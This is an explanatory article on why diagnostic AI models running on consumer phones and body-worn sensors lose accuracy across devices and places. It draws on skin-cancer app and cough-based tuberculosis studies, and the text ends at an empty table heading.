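# Validating Clinical AI on Consumer Phones and Sensors

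## What changes when a diagnostic model runs on a phone its developer does not control?

Clinical AI is software that uses data about a person to estimate whether they have a disease. It relies on a model, a program that has learned from many earlier cases with a known diagnosis which patterns go with the disease. Many of these models use data from hospital equipment, but a growing number run on ordinary phones, tablets and watches. The cameras, microphones, motion detectors and optical sensors in these devices can pick up medically useful signals, such as the look of a mole, the sound of a cough or the pulse at the wrist. These tests need no new instrument and can reach people who live far from a clinic.

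The developer of diagnostic software does not usually make the phone it runs on. The user chooses the phone, and the manufacturer designs its camera and changes its software whenever it wants. The phone is therefore an uncontrolled device, one that the developer neither supplies nor maintains. Validating a test means showing by measurement that it gives right answers for the people and equipment it will be used with, which is harder when the equipment is whatever phone the user owns.

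*An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* evaluates SkinVision, a Dutch app for Android phones and iPhones that assesses skin marks people photograph at home. The app first checks that the photograph is sharp and that the mark is centred and stands out from the surrounding skin, and it rejects images too poor to analyse. A convolutional neural network, a model that learns visual patterns from labelled pictures, then rates the mark as low or high risk for skin cancer, and the user sees the result. During the evaluation, dermatologists also reviewed every photograph and could send a correction within 48 hours. Earlier studies had put the network's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom a test flags) at 87–95% and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears) at 70–78%.

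### The acquisition chain

Those percentages reflect both the network and the photographs it received. The acquisition chain between the mark on the arm and the network consists of the surroundings, how the phone is handled, the sensor, the phone's processing and file compression.

The image depends first on the light in the room, which may be daylight or a yellowish bulb, and on the distance and angle at which the user holds the phone. The light then passes through a small lens onto a small sensor. Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile Computational Photography*, give a typical phone sensor as about 5 by 4 millimetres, against 36 by 24 in many professional cameras, and estimate that a phone's narrow aperture admits about a hundred times less light. The raw signal is therefore noisy, and phone manufacturers compensate with computation.

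After the sensor captures a picture, the phone processes it in a fraction of a second. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so software estimates the other two colour values from neighbouring pixels. The filters respond to colour differently from one sensor model to another, and the phone converts their readings to a common scale. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light in the room and corrects for it, so that white paper looks white under a yellow bulb. A lookup table then replaces the resulting colours with more attractive ones. Specialists tune that table by eye, sometimes with a separate adjustment for skin tones, and a manufacturer may sell the same camera with different colour settings in different parts of the world. Tone mapping reduces the sensor's thousand or more brightness levels to as few as 256, often raising the contrast. Noise reduction smooths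 the image and can blur fine detail if it goes too far. Most phones also shoot a burst of frames and merge them; Google's HDR+ method combines two to eight. Finally, the phone compresses the picture, usually into a JPEG file.

Delbracio and colleagues explain that this processing serves to make a pleasing photograph. But it also alters the colour, texture and edges of a mark, which a skin model relies on. An app that analyses ordinary phone photographs is affected by all of these choices. The model turns the image into a numerical score, and the test reports a positive result, in this case "high risk", when the score is above the threshold.

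### The contrast with a hospital instrument

A hospital scanner also has an acquisition chain, but people look after it. The hospital buys a scanner model with a published specification. Technicians calibrate it against test objects with known properties, engineers service it on a schedule, and trained staff position each patient according to a protocol. A developer can find out which scanners its customers own.

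A model can perform worse on images from a scanner it wasn't trained on. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on another's, using seven public datasets. They measured performance as ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased person above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing the manufacturer lowered ROC-AUC by an average of 0.02 for CT scans, 0.07 for X-rays and 0.10 for MRI. The researchers attribute the small drop for CT to its standardised acquisition. The ranking of X-ray and MRI is less certain, because much of the MRI average comes from a single prostate model that fell from 0.79 to 0.51. Without that model, the average loss for MRI would be about 0.03. If standardisation is what protects a model, phone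 photography offers little protection because it is hardly standardised.

Phone manufacturers do not have to keep their cameras consistent for the sake of a medical app. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's policy in *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the agency regulates the software's medical function and does not treat a company as a medical device manufacturer merely because its phone could run such software.

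### Four kinds of change

**Hardware.** Lenses, sensors and colour filters differ between phone models, and there are many models. The 1,976 participants in *Investigating Measurement Equivalence of Smartphone Sensor–Based Assessments* (Kriara, Dondelinger and colleagues, 2025) used 206 of them. *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology* (Kang and Kim, 2025) compared skin colour in photographs of 965 Korean faces from a professional camera, a tablet and a phone. On the scale it used, people begin to notice a colour difference at about 2.3, and the clinical limit is 2. The phone differed from the professional camera by 10.6 on average, and no pair of images came within the limit. Part of that gap was due to lighting, because the professional camera was in a measurement room with its own lights, while the phone and tablet pictures were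 taken in a waiting room with ceiling lights. The difference between the phone and the tablet, which shared the waiting room, is a better guide to the hardware's effect, and it was still 7.4.

**The phone's software.** A software update can change the pictures a phone takes, even when the lens and sensor stay the same. Google's *Real Tone* describes how the company reworked the white balance and automatic exposure of its Pixel phones so that darker skin looks natural in photographs. For a skin model trained on images from before that change, the new pictures are a different kind of input, and only testing can show whether the model does better or worse on them. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar event in breast screening in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. When a hypothetical update from the scanner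 manufacturer made the images sharper, the balance between the model's sensitivity and specificity shifted suddenly and substantially. They point out that a model's developer has little say over real updates.

When people photograph their own nails, the angle, distance, shadows, lighting and background vary, according to Marode, Bhangdiya and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Nail Diagnostics*. Patients can still take good photographs. In *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, 85% of 71 photographs that patients had taken of their eczema were of good quality and 9% were bad. But most of these patients had taken pictures to show to a doctor, who can make sense of a tilted or yellowish photograph that may be unlike anything in a model's training data. People follow instructions less reliably on harder tasks. When Kriara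 and colleagues had participants do unsupervised phone tests of movement and thinking, the participants followed the instructions in 99% of the runs of a pinching test but only 62% of the runs of a test that involved walking and turning.

Studies of skin apps have often left out this source of variation. The systematic review *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* covered nine studies of six apps, in which clinicians, not phone users, chose the skin marks and took the pictures. Even so, many of the images could not be evaluated. Partly because those studies were weak, a 2026 review, *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, concludes that current evidence does not support phone apps as standalone tests for melanoma.

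**The people tested.** People who use an app on general sale differ from those in its studies. Prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease, is usually much lower among them. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, tested a skin model called DERM in British dermatology clinics, where biopsies confirmed cancer in about four in ten marks. The proportion will almost always be far lower among people photographing their own moles at home. Users' skin colour may differ too. Only 12 of the 544 patients in the main analysis had one of the three darkest of the six standard skin types, and none of those with the two darkest types had a skin cancer, so the study could not measure sensitivity for those two types. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image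 Set*, the makers of skin-diagnosis apps have mostly trained them on images that lack diversity in skin tone.

Device shift is a difference in hardware or software between the devices a model was built on and those it is used on that changes the model's input. In practice it is hard to separate from a change in the people using the devices, because people do not choose phones at random. In a study by Kriara and colleagues, 88% of participants without multiple sclerosis used Apple devices, compared with 77% of those who said they had the disease.

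*Comparative Assessment of Multimodal Sensor Data Quality* reports that, in data from the phones of 3,000 people, Android phones could be told from iPhones with up to 98% accuracy from measures of sensor data quality alone. A model trained on raw data in which Android phones were more common among the sick could therefore raise its apparent accuracy by recognising the phone. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that goes with the disease in its training data, such as the recording device, instead of the disease itself. New data from the same source will not expose the shortcut, because phone and disease are linked there too. External validation, which means testing a finished model on data collected by other people, in other places or on other devices, is more likely to expose it.

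### A worked example: one threshold, three phones

Device shift can do harm even when a model uses no shortcut and still tells the sick from the healthy as well as before. Suppose a model's scores follow bell-shaped normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for healthy people and 2.563 for people with the disease. The developer sets the threshold at 1.282, halfway between the two means. A healthy person then scores below the threshold with probability Φ(1.282), which is 0.90, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A diseased person scores above it with probability Φ(2.563 − 1.282), also 0.90. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 90%.

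The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The diseased score minus the healthy score has mean 2.563 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the ROC-AUC is Φ(2.563/√2) = Φ(1.81), or about 0.965.

If a new phone's processing darkens marks slightly and raises every score by 0.5, for sick and healthy people alike, the gap between any two people's scores on that phone doesn't change, so the ROC-AUC is still 0.965. But the threshold is still 1.282 while the mean healthy score has risen to 0.5, so specificity falls to Φ(0.782), about 78%. On another phone that lowers every score by 0.5, sensitivity falls to 78% instead. The table shows the consequences for 10,000 people at a prevalence of 1% (100 with the disease and 9,900 without).

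| Phone | ROC-AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 0.965 | 90% | 90% | 990 | 10 |
| Adds 0.5 to every score | 0.965 | 96% | 78% | about 2,150 | about 4 |
| Subtracts 0.5 from every score | 0.965 | 78% | 96% | about 370 | about 22 |

On the developer's phone, 1,080 people get a positive result, and 90 of them, or 8%, have the disease. On the phone that adds 0.5, about 2,250 people get a positive result, and only 4% of them have the disease. The phone that subtracts 0.5 gives far fewer positive results, but it misses more than twice as many people who are ill as the developer's phone does. False positives far outnumber true ones because so few of the people tested have the disease. If 40% of the 10,000 had it, as in a specialist clinic, the original test would produce 600 false positives and 3,600 true ones.

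A study that pooled the phones could miss the problem. If half the participants used the phone that adds 0.5 and half used the one that subtracts it, sensitivity and specificity would both be about 87% and the ROC-AUC about 0.95, which are respectable results but not accurate for either phone.

Suppose a phone adds random noise with standard deviation 1 to each score, instead of a fixed amount. The ROC-AUC then falls to 0.90, and sensitivity and specificity both fall to about 82%. A low ROC-AUC on a new phone is therefore a warning. But a high one on every phone does not show that one threshold suits them all, because the ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores on each phone, not on where the threshold falls among them.

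### The same pattern in measured data

Real devices do not add a neat constant, yet Roschewitz and colleagues found much the same thing with breast X-rays. They fixed the threshold of a cancer-detection model on images from one manufacturer's scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, and then ran the model on images from three other manufacturers. The ROC-AUC carried over to all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity did not. With one scanner, sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.30. When the researchers realigned the scores to match those from the original scanner, the sum rose to 1.65. The information had been in the images all along, and the threshold was in the wrong place. (In the worked example the same sum falls only from 1.80 to 1.75, so the invented phones are mild by comparison.)

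A model's sensitivity at a fixed threshold can change even when the device manufacturer stays the same. In *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, all the images came from one vendor's machines, yet thresholds that gave 90% sensitivity in one dataset gave between 74% and 97% in the others.

Sometimes the ranking and the threshold both fail. In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and chose a threshold meant to give at least 95% sensitivity. Sensitivity was 94% on held-out images from the same collection but 43% on 1,744 images from a different collection, where the ROC-AUC also fell from 0.98 to 0.86. A much lower threshold raised sensitivity on the second collection to 68%, so the choice of threshold explains only part of the loss. The collections differed in cameras, patients and mix of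 disease, and the results don't show how much each difference contributed.

Among these studies, Marsden and colleagues provide the best comparison of phones, because they photographed the same marks with an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10. The ROC-AUC for the two most common skin cancers was similar on all three, between 0.85 and 0.90. With fixed thresholds, sensitivity for cancer was also steady at 95–96%, but specificity was 42% on the iPhone 6S, 45% on the iPhone 11 and 55% on the Samsung. The model gave a mark the same label on both iPhones 73% of the time, but on an iPhone and the Samsung only 60–62% of the time. Some of that disagreement would probably arise between any two photographs, even from a single phone. Conditions were also easier than they would be in a home, since the pictures were taken in dermatology clinics on phones with a magnifying lens attached. Several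 of the researchers work for Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, and they suggest adjusting the thresholds to each camera. That is manageable with three phones, but it requires confirmed diagnoses for marks photographed on every phone model. A developer whose users bring their own phones will not have these for a newly released phone.

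## Do sound-based tests detect the disease or the recording?

Illness can change the sound of a cough, a breath or a voice, which any phone can record. Developers have used such recordings to build tests for tuberculosis, COVID-19 and other diseases. Their models usually work from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Frequency is measured in hertz (Hz), or vibrations per second. The phone and its surroundings also affect the spectrogram.

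### What a phone does to a cough

Distance and the room change the sound of a cough before it reaches the microphone. Sound spreads out as it travels, and in open air its level drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A cough is therefore about 4 decibels weaker at a microphone 50 centimetres away than at one 30 centimetres away, while the background noise stays the same. Indoors, the walls add echoes.

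Every microphone picks up some frequencies better than others. This pattern, called its frequency response, depends on the microphone and on any opening, case or cover in front of it. Automatic gain control then raises the recording level for quiet sounds and lowers it for loud ones, which can flatten the difference between a cough's loud initial burst and its quieter tail. Noise suppression, which phones have mainly for calls, is designed to keep speech and remove everything else, and a cough can resemble noise more than speech.

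The phone stores sound as a series of measurements. A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, the number of measurements per second. At 16,000 samples per second, a common choice for medical models, it holds nothing above 8,000 Hz. Compression may then remove detail that a human listener would hardly miss but a model might use.

Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* that the microphones and sound processing in consumer phones are undocumented. A developer therefore can't look up a phone's effect on a recording and subtract it. In practice, models of lung sounds built with one type of device perform poorly on another, as Samsung researchers describe in *Device Invariant Deep Neural Networks for Pulmonary Audio Event Detection*.

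Disease may change the sound only slightly by comparison. In *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis*, Ma, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) averaged the frequencies in coughs from 500 people in Zambia. The coughs of people with tuberculosis had slightly less energy around 200 Hz and slightly more above 1,500 Hz than other people's. A microphone that is slightly more sensitive to high frequencies could give a healthy person's cough much the same profile.

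### The lesson of the COVID-19 tests

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that models could recognise COVID-19 from recordings of coughs or speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested this on recordings from 67,842 people in the UK who had taken a laboratory test for the virus, 23,514 of whom were infected. At first the models reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85, in line with the earlier reports. But people who feel ill are more likely to seek a test, so infection and symptoms were correlated in the sample. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of similar age and sex with similar symptoms, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.62. A simple score based on self-reported symptoms did better than the audio models.

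The models seem to have learned to recognise people who were ill, and most of the ill people in this sample had COVID-19. That shortcut probably had little to do with microphones.

A smaller comparison also points to differences between places. *Making cough count*, a doctoral thesis (Zimmer, 2025), describes models trained on the coughs of 605 adults in Lima and Montreal. The Lima model scored 0.71 on other people from Lima, and the Montreal model scored 0.53 on other people from Montreal. Each scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, on coughs from the other city.

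### The CODA challenge and the test in Peru

Sound-based tests are easier to study for tuberculosis, because laboratories can confirm the diagnosis from sputum and several teams have published their recordings. The need is also greater, since the disease kills over a million people a year and many cases go undetected. The World Health Organization's target for a triage test, used to decide who should get a laboratory test, is at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

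The largest effort so far is the CODA challenge, an open competition that ran from October 2022 to February 2023. *Accelerating Cough-Based Algorithms for Pulmonary Tuberculosis Screening* (2025) describes its data, from 2,143 adults with at least two weeks of cough at outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. About a quarter had tuberculosis. A phone app recorded each cough as a half-second clip, and 11 teams built models that used only the sound. The organisers tested the models on participants who were not in the training data, and the best model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.743.

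*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) cites a team that reached a higher score on the same data, 0.91, by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of a dataset and testing on the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores are inflated if one person's coughs end up in both parts, because the model can then recognise the person. Whether or not that happened here, 0.91 and 0.743 were both measured on CODA data.

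Zimmer ran the 11 models, unchanged, on the coughs of 303 adults at health facilities in Lima, 97 of whom had tuberculosis. The recording procedure was nearly the same as in the challenge. Participants held a phone about 30 centimetres from the mouth and coughed 5 to 10 times into the same app, in a private tent or sampling area. The phone was a Xiaomi Redmi 9A for everyone. As *External validation of cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* (2026) reports, the ROC-AUCs fell from 0.689–0.743 in the challenge to 0.480–0.615 in Peru. (The thesis lists one more model, at 0.645 in the challenge, which was also the weakest in Peru.)

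The best model in the challenge was also the best in Peru, but its score fell from 0.743 to 0.615. With its threshold set to catch 90% of people with tuberculosis, it correctly ruled out tuberculosis in 35% of people without the disease in the challenge and 24% in Peru. It was already far short of the 70% target in the challenge. In Peru, about three in four people without tuberculosis would still have been sent for a laboratory test.

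The app, clip length and instructions were the same, so the drop in scores must come from the phones, the surroundings, the people, or a shortcut that raised the original scores and no longer worked. Zimmer stresses differences in population and recommends models built for each setting. Differences in phone hardware may also have contributed, according to the thesis, although the challenge data already came from several phones.

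### Three datasets and two kinds of model

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by training models on one tuberculosis dataset and testing them on others. They used recordings from three CODA countries, a dataset from Nairobi and one from Zambia. The Nairobi dataset comes from *TBscreen*, in which Sharma, Nduba and colleagues recorded 149 people with tuberculosis and 46 with other respiratory illnesses in a controlled setting. Participants coughed naturally and on request while three microphones recorded them simultaneously. In Zambia, three phones and a professional audio recorder captured people coughing on request at two clinics.

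Zhang and colleagues compared classical and deep-learning models to see whether the choice of method mattered. The classical models were standard statistical classifiers that used either hand-designed measurements of the sound or the output of a general-purpose audio network. The deep-learning models were neural networks that other researchers had trained on large audio or image collections, and that the team adapted to cough spectrograms. In each split, the team put all of a person's coughs in either the training data or the test data. It also balanced the training data by place, device and diagnosis, so that a model would gain less from recognising the device.

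Within their own datasets, the models did moderately well. The best deep-learning result was 0.76 in Zambia, followed by 0.73 in Nairobi and 0.64 in CODA. The classical models reached 0.69, 0.71 and 0.63 respectively. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers chose each model's settings using the same test results they reported.

The models often scored below 0.6 on datasets they weren't trained on. The deep-learning model trained in Zambia reached 0.63 on the natural coughs from Nairobi and 0.58 on CODA. The models trained in Nairobi and on CODA scored below 0.6 on every other dataset the researchers tried. None of the methods fixed this, and the scores varied far more with the pair of training and test datasets than with the type of model.

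The Zambian model scored 0.74 on the requested coughs from Nairobi, an apparent exception, but the test set included too few people without tuberculosis to show that the model works in Kenya. It had at most 38 people on any microphone, and over 80% of them had the disease, leaving about half a dozen without it.

### What the models had learned instead

Zhang and colleagues used the general-purpose audio network to turn each cough into a long list of numbers, then mapped the distances between different groups of coughs. The three datasets hardly overlapped, and within each one, the groups from different devices and places lay far apart. Coughs from people with and without tuberculosis in the same dataset often lay close together. On a map useful for diagnosis, coughs from people with tuberculosis would lie together whatever the phone.

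Nobody had trained that network to find tuberculosis, so it isn't very surprising that it picks up differences between rooms and microphones. The map shows that a diagnostic model could use those differences as a shortcut, but it can't show whether one does.

The CODA data offer more direct evidence. The researchers closely reproduced the challenge's best model and compared its average predicted probability of tuberculosis in each country with the share of participants there who had the disease. Among people without tuberculosis, the average prediction rose by 1.20 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence, and prevalence accounted for 95% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.95). Among people with tuberculosis, the slope was 1.30 and R² was 0.89. A program that ignored the cough and reported each country's prevalence would have a slope of 1, so the model's average predictions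 differed between countries by more than prevalence did.

The fitted line puts the predicted probability of tuberculosis about 38 percentage points higher for a participant without the disease in Madagascar, where 48% of those recorded had it, than for one in Tanzania, where 16% did. If both countries used the same threshold, a model like this would flag nearly everyone where prevalence is high and almost no one where it is low.

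The R² of 0.95 calls for some caution because the researchers trained their models on only three CODA countries. If the line was also fitted to only three points, an R² at least that high would occur by chance about one time in seven. The slope is better evidence than the R² because it is steep and appears in people with and without the disease.

A program that recognised only the phone could reach an ROC-AUC of about 0.63 in the three CODA countries that the study used for training. Each country had one phone model, and tuberculosis rates among participants were 48% in Madagascar (Motorola), 40% in Vietnam (Oppo) and 16% in Tanzania (Nokia). Suppose the program ranks participants by phone, with the Motorola first, then the Oppo, then the Nokia. A random participant with tuberculosis would have a higher-ranked phone than a random participant without it 45% of the time, and the same phone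 35% of the time. Counting ties as half, the ROC-AUC is 0.45 + 0.35/2, or about 0.63.

Zhang and colleagues' own CODA models scored 0.63 and 0.64. Their balanced training data should have discouraged the phone shortcut, so matching the shortcut's score does not prove that these models used it. But a score of that size is not evidence that a model has learned anything about the lungs.

The researchers also tried a more cautious version of the challenge model. They cut out frequencies above 8,000 Hz, trimmed each clip to the cough itself, used a different network, and balanced the training data by country as well as diagnosis. The slope fell to 0.33 for both groups but did not reach zero. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear which ones helped.

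### The same cough on four devices

In CODA, the phone and the country vary together. The Zambian data are more useful for isolating the effect of the device, because several devices often recorded the same cough at the same time. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on recordings from one device (a Pixel 3a, a Galaxy A12, a Galaxy A22 or the professional recorder) and tested it on the others, always using people whose coughs were not in the training data. Models generally did worse on a new device than on the one they were trained on.

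Next, the researchers trained on three devices and tested on the fourth. When the recorder was the unseen device, the model trained on all three phones reached a ROC-AUC of 0.732, compared with 0.675 for the Pixel alone, 0.655 for the Galaxy A12 and 0.725 for the Galaxy A22. The phones had recorded almost the same people, so combining them added variety in devices but hardly any in patients. The combined model kept its advantage when the researchers cut its training data to the size of a single phone's.

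Zhang and colleagues compare the combined model with the average of the three single phones, 0.685, which gives a gain of about 0.05. The gain over the Galaxy A22 alone is 0.007. The study lists recorder data for 210 people, of whom about 34 had tuberculosis, so a difference that small means little. Using a variety of phones mainly protected the model against an unlucky choice of phone, which is still useful to a developer who cannot tell in advance which phone is the good one.

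### A questionnaire travels better

Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple model without sound, using age, sex, smoking, HIV status, previous tuberculosis, cough duration, fever, weight loss and night sweats. Trained in Zambia, it scored 0.75 there, 0.65 in Nairobi and 0.66 on CODA. The best sound model from Zambia scored 0.76 there, but 0.63 on Nairobi's natural coughs and 0.58 on CODA.

The questionnaire model was also sensitive to location. Weight loss raised the predicted risk of tuberculosis in all three datasets, but smoking raised it in the model trained in Zambia and lowered it in the other two. Previous tuberculosis raised it in the models from Zambia and Nairobi and lowered it in the one from CODA. Still, a nurse asking nine questions would have done about as well as the cough model in Zambia and better almost everywhere else.

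### Body-worn sensors

Earbuds, smart glasses and collars can pick up a cough through bone and tissue instead of air. Tissue muffles high frequencies, so these recordings differ greatly from the phone recordings a model may have been built on. In *BCoughBench*, Sanap, Desikan and Lobaton (2026) estimated how this difference affects five existing audio models trained on large collections of health or general sounds. Across nine tasks, including detecting tuberculosis and COVID-19, the average ROC-AUC fell from 0.785 on phone recordings to between 0.689 and 0.723, depending on the sensor. For tuberculosis, it was only 0.648 on phone recordings and between 0.559 and 0.618 on the sensors.

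The sensor recordings in this study were simulated, however. Sanap and colleagues converted phone recordings with software that imitates five sensors: an accelerometer on the forehead, two kinds of in-ear microphone, a pickup at the temple and a throat microphone. The software learned the conversion from the French speech of 188 people, recorded through the air and through the body at the same time. A cough is a sudden burst, quite unlike speech, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not compared the simulated recordings with coughs recorded by real body-worn sensors.

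One result casts doubt on the simulation. In the Zambian data, telling men's coughs from women's was easy on the phone recordings (0.954) and nearly impossible on every simulated sensor (0.596–0.628). The researchers suggest that tissue removes the high frequencies that distinguish the two. But by their own account the forehead sensor keeps sound up to about 8,000 Hz, the highest frequency a recording with 16,000 samples per second can hold, and it still scored only 0.609. On an Indian dataset, the same task became slightly easier with the forehead sensor. The conversion, or some peculiarity of the Zambian recordings, is a more likely explanation than lost frequencies.

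The benchmark may also overstate performance. Sanap and colleagues trained a new final layer for each model on the simulated recordings from each sensor, then reported the best of the five models. Their scores therefore show how much useful information a sensor might preserve for a developer who has labelled data from that sensor. Without such retraining, a model built for phone recordings could do worse on earbud recordings.

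### The best case for sound

Ma and colleagues make the strongest case among these studies that a cough carries information about tuberculosis. They recruited 201 people with confirmed tuberculosis, 150 with other respiratory diseases and 149 healthy people at two hospitals in Lusaka. Each person coughed in a foam-lined shed in front of two studio microphones and two Samsung phones. The best sound-only model distinguished tuberculosis patients from the other two groups combined with a ROC-AUC of 0.852 on the studio recordings and 0.835 on the phone recordings. When compared with only the other respiratory patients, a harder and more useful test, it scored 0.801 and 0.785.

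The small loss on phones is encouraging, but the model had trained on recordings from the same two phones as well as from the studio microphones. The study therefore does not show how well the model would work on a third phone.

The researchers also looked for shortcuts a model could take, and found one. A model trained and tested only on the background noise between coughs scored 0.699. The recording schedule probably explains why: 48% of the tuberculosis patients came on days when the team recorded only tuberculosis patients. A program that recognised those days perfectly and guessed for everyone else would score 0.48 + 0.52/2, or 0.74. Infection control introduced other regularities, because the team recorded tuberculosis patients after the other participants and covered the microphone with a piece of disposable gown that it changed every day.

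Ma and colleagues answer that their cough model's performance fell to 0.586 when they gave it only background noise, and they conclude that it relied mainly on the coughs. The check counts in their favour, and few other teams have done anything like it. But it doesn't rule out that the model also used the recording conditions. A model trained on coughs may do badly on noise alone because that is unlike its training data, and still use the same noise, or the muffling from that day's gown, when it accompanies a cough.

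With answers about symptoms and patient details added, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.921, and the researchers report 90.3% sensitivity and 73.1% specificity, which would meet the World Health Organization's target. But the two figures appear to be swapped. Sensitivity depends only on the people with tuberculosis, and the same 201 were used in every comparison. Yet the reported sensitivity changes with the comparison group, while the reported specificity hardly changes. Also, with 201 people who have the disease and 299 who do not, the reported figures would make about 69% of positive results correct, but the paper gives 83%. Its numbers fit if the model caught 73.1% of tuberculosis cases and correctly ruled it out in 90.3% of the other participants. In that case, the paper's threshold misses the target, though another might reach it.

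Testing against healthy volunteers also inflates the combined model's results. By design, none of the volunteers had symptoms, so a single question about symptoms separated them from the patients almost perfectly. A triage test would mostly be used on people who are already coughing. The combined model's ROC-AUC was 0.842 against the patients with other respiratory diseases.

Some developers count coughs instead of analyzing their sound. In *Evaluating Smartphone-Based Cough Monitoring for Tuberculosis Screening and Triage in Uganda*, people with tuberculosis coughed more often than people without it. Among patients at health facilities, the median was 6.7 coughs an hour for those with tuberculosis and 2.4 for those without. The ROC-AUC of the count was 0.76 there and 0.69 in community screening. Counting only requires software that can tell coughs from other noises, so it should depend less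 on the fine detail of the recording, although a distant or muffled phone will still miss coughs. But cough counting is not a finished test. At 90% sensitivity, its specificity was 46% in the facilities and 20% in the community, and only 197 of the 884 people enrolled had both a valid recording and a known diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues' models often scored somewhat above chance on datasets from elsewhere, which would be hard to explain if coughs held no information about tuberculosis. The signal seems to be real but weak, and recording conditions easily obscure it.

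### Device, place and people

How much of the loss comes from the phone? The comparisons differ in what changed between training and testing.

| Comparison | What changed | ROC-AUC before | ROC-AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: studio microphones to phones, both in the training data | Microphone | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Zambian phones to a recorder at the same clinics | Microphone | 0.76 | 0.72 |
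| Zhang and colleagues: Zambia to natural coughs in Nairobi | Microphones, place, people, type of cough | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues: Zambia to CODA | Phones, place, people | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Zimmer: best CODA model to Lima | Phone, place, people | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues: questionnaire, Zambia to CODA | Place, people | 0.75 | 0.66 |

A new microphone in the same clinic lowered scores by 0.02 to 0.04, and a new country with new phones lowered them by 0.12 to 0.18. By these numbers, the device alone explains only a minor part of the loss, but they probably understate its effect. All the devices in Zambia recorded in the same room at the same time, two of the three phones came from one manufacturer, and the models had trained on more than one device. Models trained on a single phone scored as low as 0.655 on the recorder.

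Zhang and colleagues argue that recording conditions, including the phone, the room and the protocol, are the main cause of the sound model's drop in performance on CODA. Their evidence is that the questionnaire's performance dropped only half as much, despite the same change of population. The difference between the two drops isn't necessarily due to recording alone, because populations may also differ in how they cough, for instance through airway anatomy, body size, other lung diseases or habit, as the researchers acknowledge. Such differences would reduce a cough model's performance without affecting a questionnaire's. The comparison shows that the patients were not simply too different for any model to work, but it doesn't show how much of the sound model's drop came from the recording and how much from the population.

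Other studies of recorded sound have the same problem. In *Respiratory Inhaler Sound Event Classification Using Self-Supervised Learning*, Shariat Panah, Franciosi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise the steps of using an inhaler from recordings made by a microphone attached to the inhaler, then tested it on smartwatch recordings. It correctly identified an average of 54% of the sounds across three types, compared with 33% for guessing. The watch recordings also came from a different kind of inhaler, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the change of microphone.

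Jeong and Kim (2025) come closer to isolating the device in *Patient Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for Lung Sound Classification Using Mobile Phone*. They recorded children's lung sounds with iPhones and electronic stethoscopes at one hospital in Seoul. A model trained on 2,701 phone recordings scored 84.1% on phone recordings of other children, averaging sensitivity and specificity. Adding 8,724 stethoscope recordings to the training data gave 83.9%. The added recordings improved the score only after the researchers changed the training method.

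Even a test on outside data can mislead if the sick and the healthy come from different collections. One external test in *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers* took its tuberculosis coughs from the Nairobi dataset and its healthy coughs from a collection in Cambridge. Any difference in microphones or rooms between the two collections is then also a difference between sick and healthy, so it can raise or lower the score without having anything to do with tuberculosis. Ma and colleagues describe a similar flaw in the original data of an Indian cough study, whose patients without tuberculosis were recorded at another hospital, a year earlier, on other equipment.

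To separate the causes, researchers would need to record the same patients on many phones, in several countries, with a similar proportion of people with the disease on every phone. Zhang and colleagues warn that adding phones could make matters worse if each new phone is used in a different clinic with a different rate of disease. They suggest that researchers could either collect far larger and better-balanced data from many phones or settle on a few devices with known and stable acoustics, which would mean giving up on the phones people already own. Choosing those devices would also take experiments. In Zambia, the Galaxy A22 was the most useful device for training, ahead of the professional recorder, although the recorder's data came from fewer people.

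## Do camera-based tests give the same answer on different phones?

A mole or a test strip looks the same from one minute to the next, so researchers can photograph it with several phones and compare the results. Few studies of camera-based tests have done this. Most used a single phone model, or compared phones used by different people in different places.

### From light to file

A phone photograph can go through more than a dozen processing steps between the sensor and the screen, according to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025). Several of these steps can alter a colour or an edge that a diagnosis depends on.

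| Step | What it changes | Signs it could affect |
|---|---|---|
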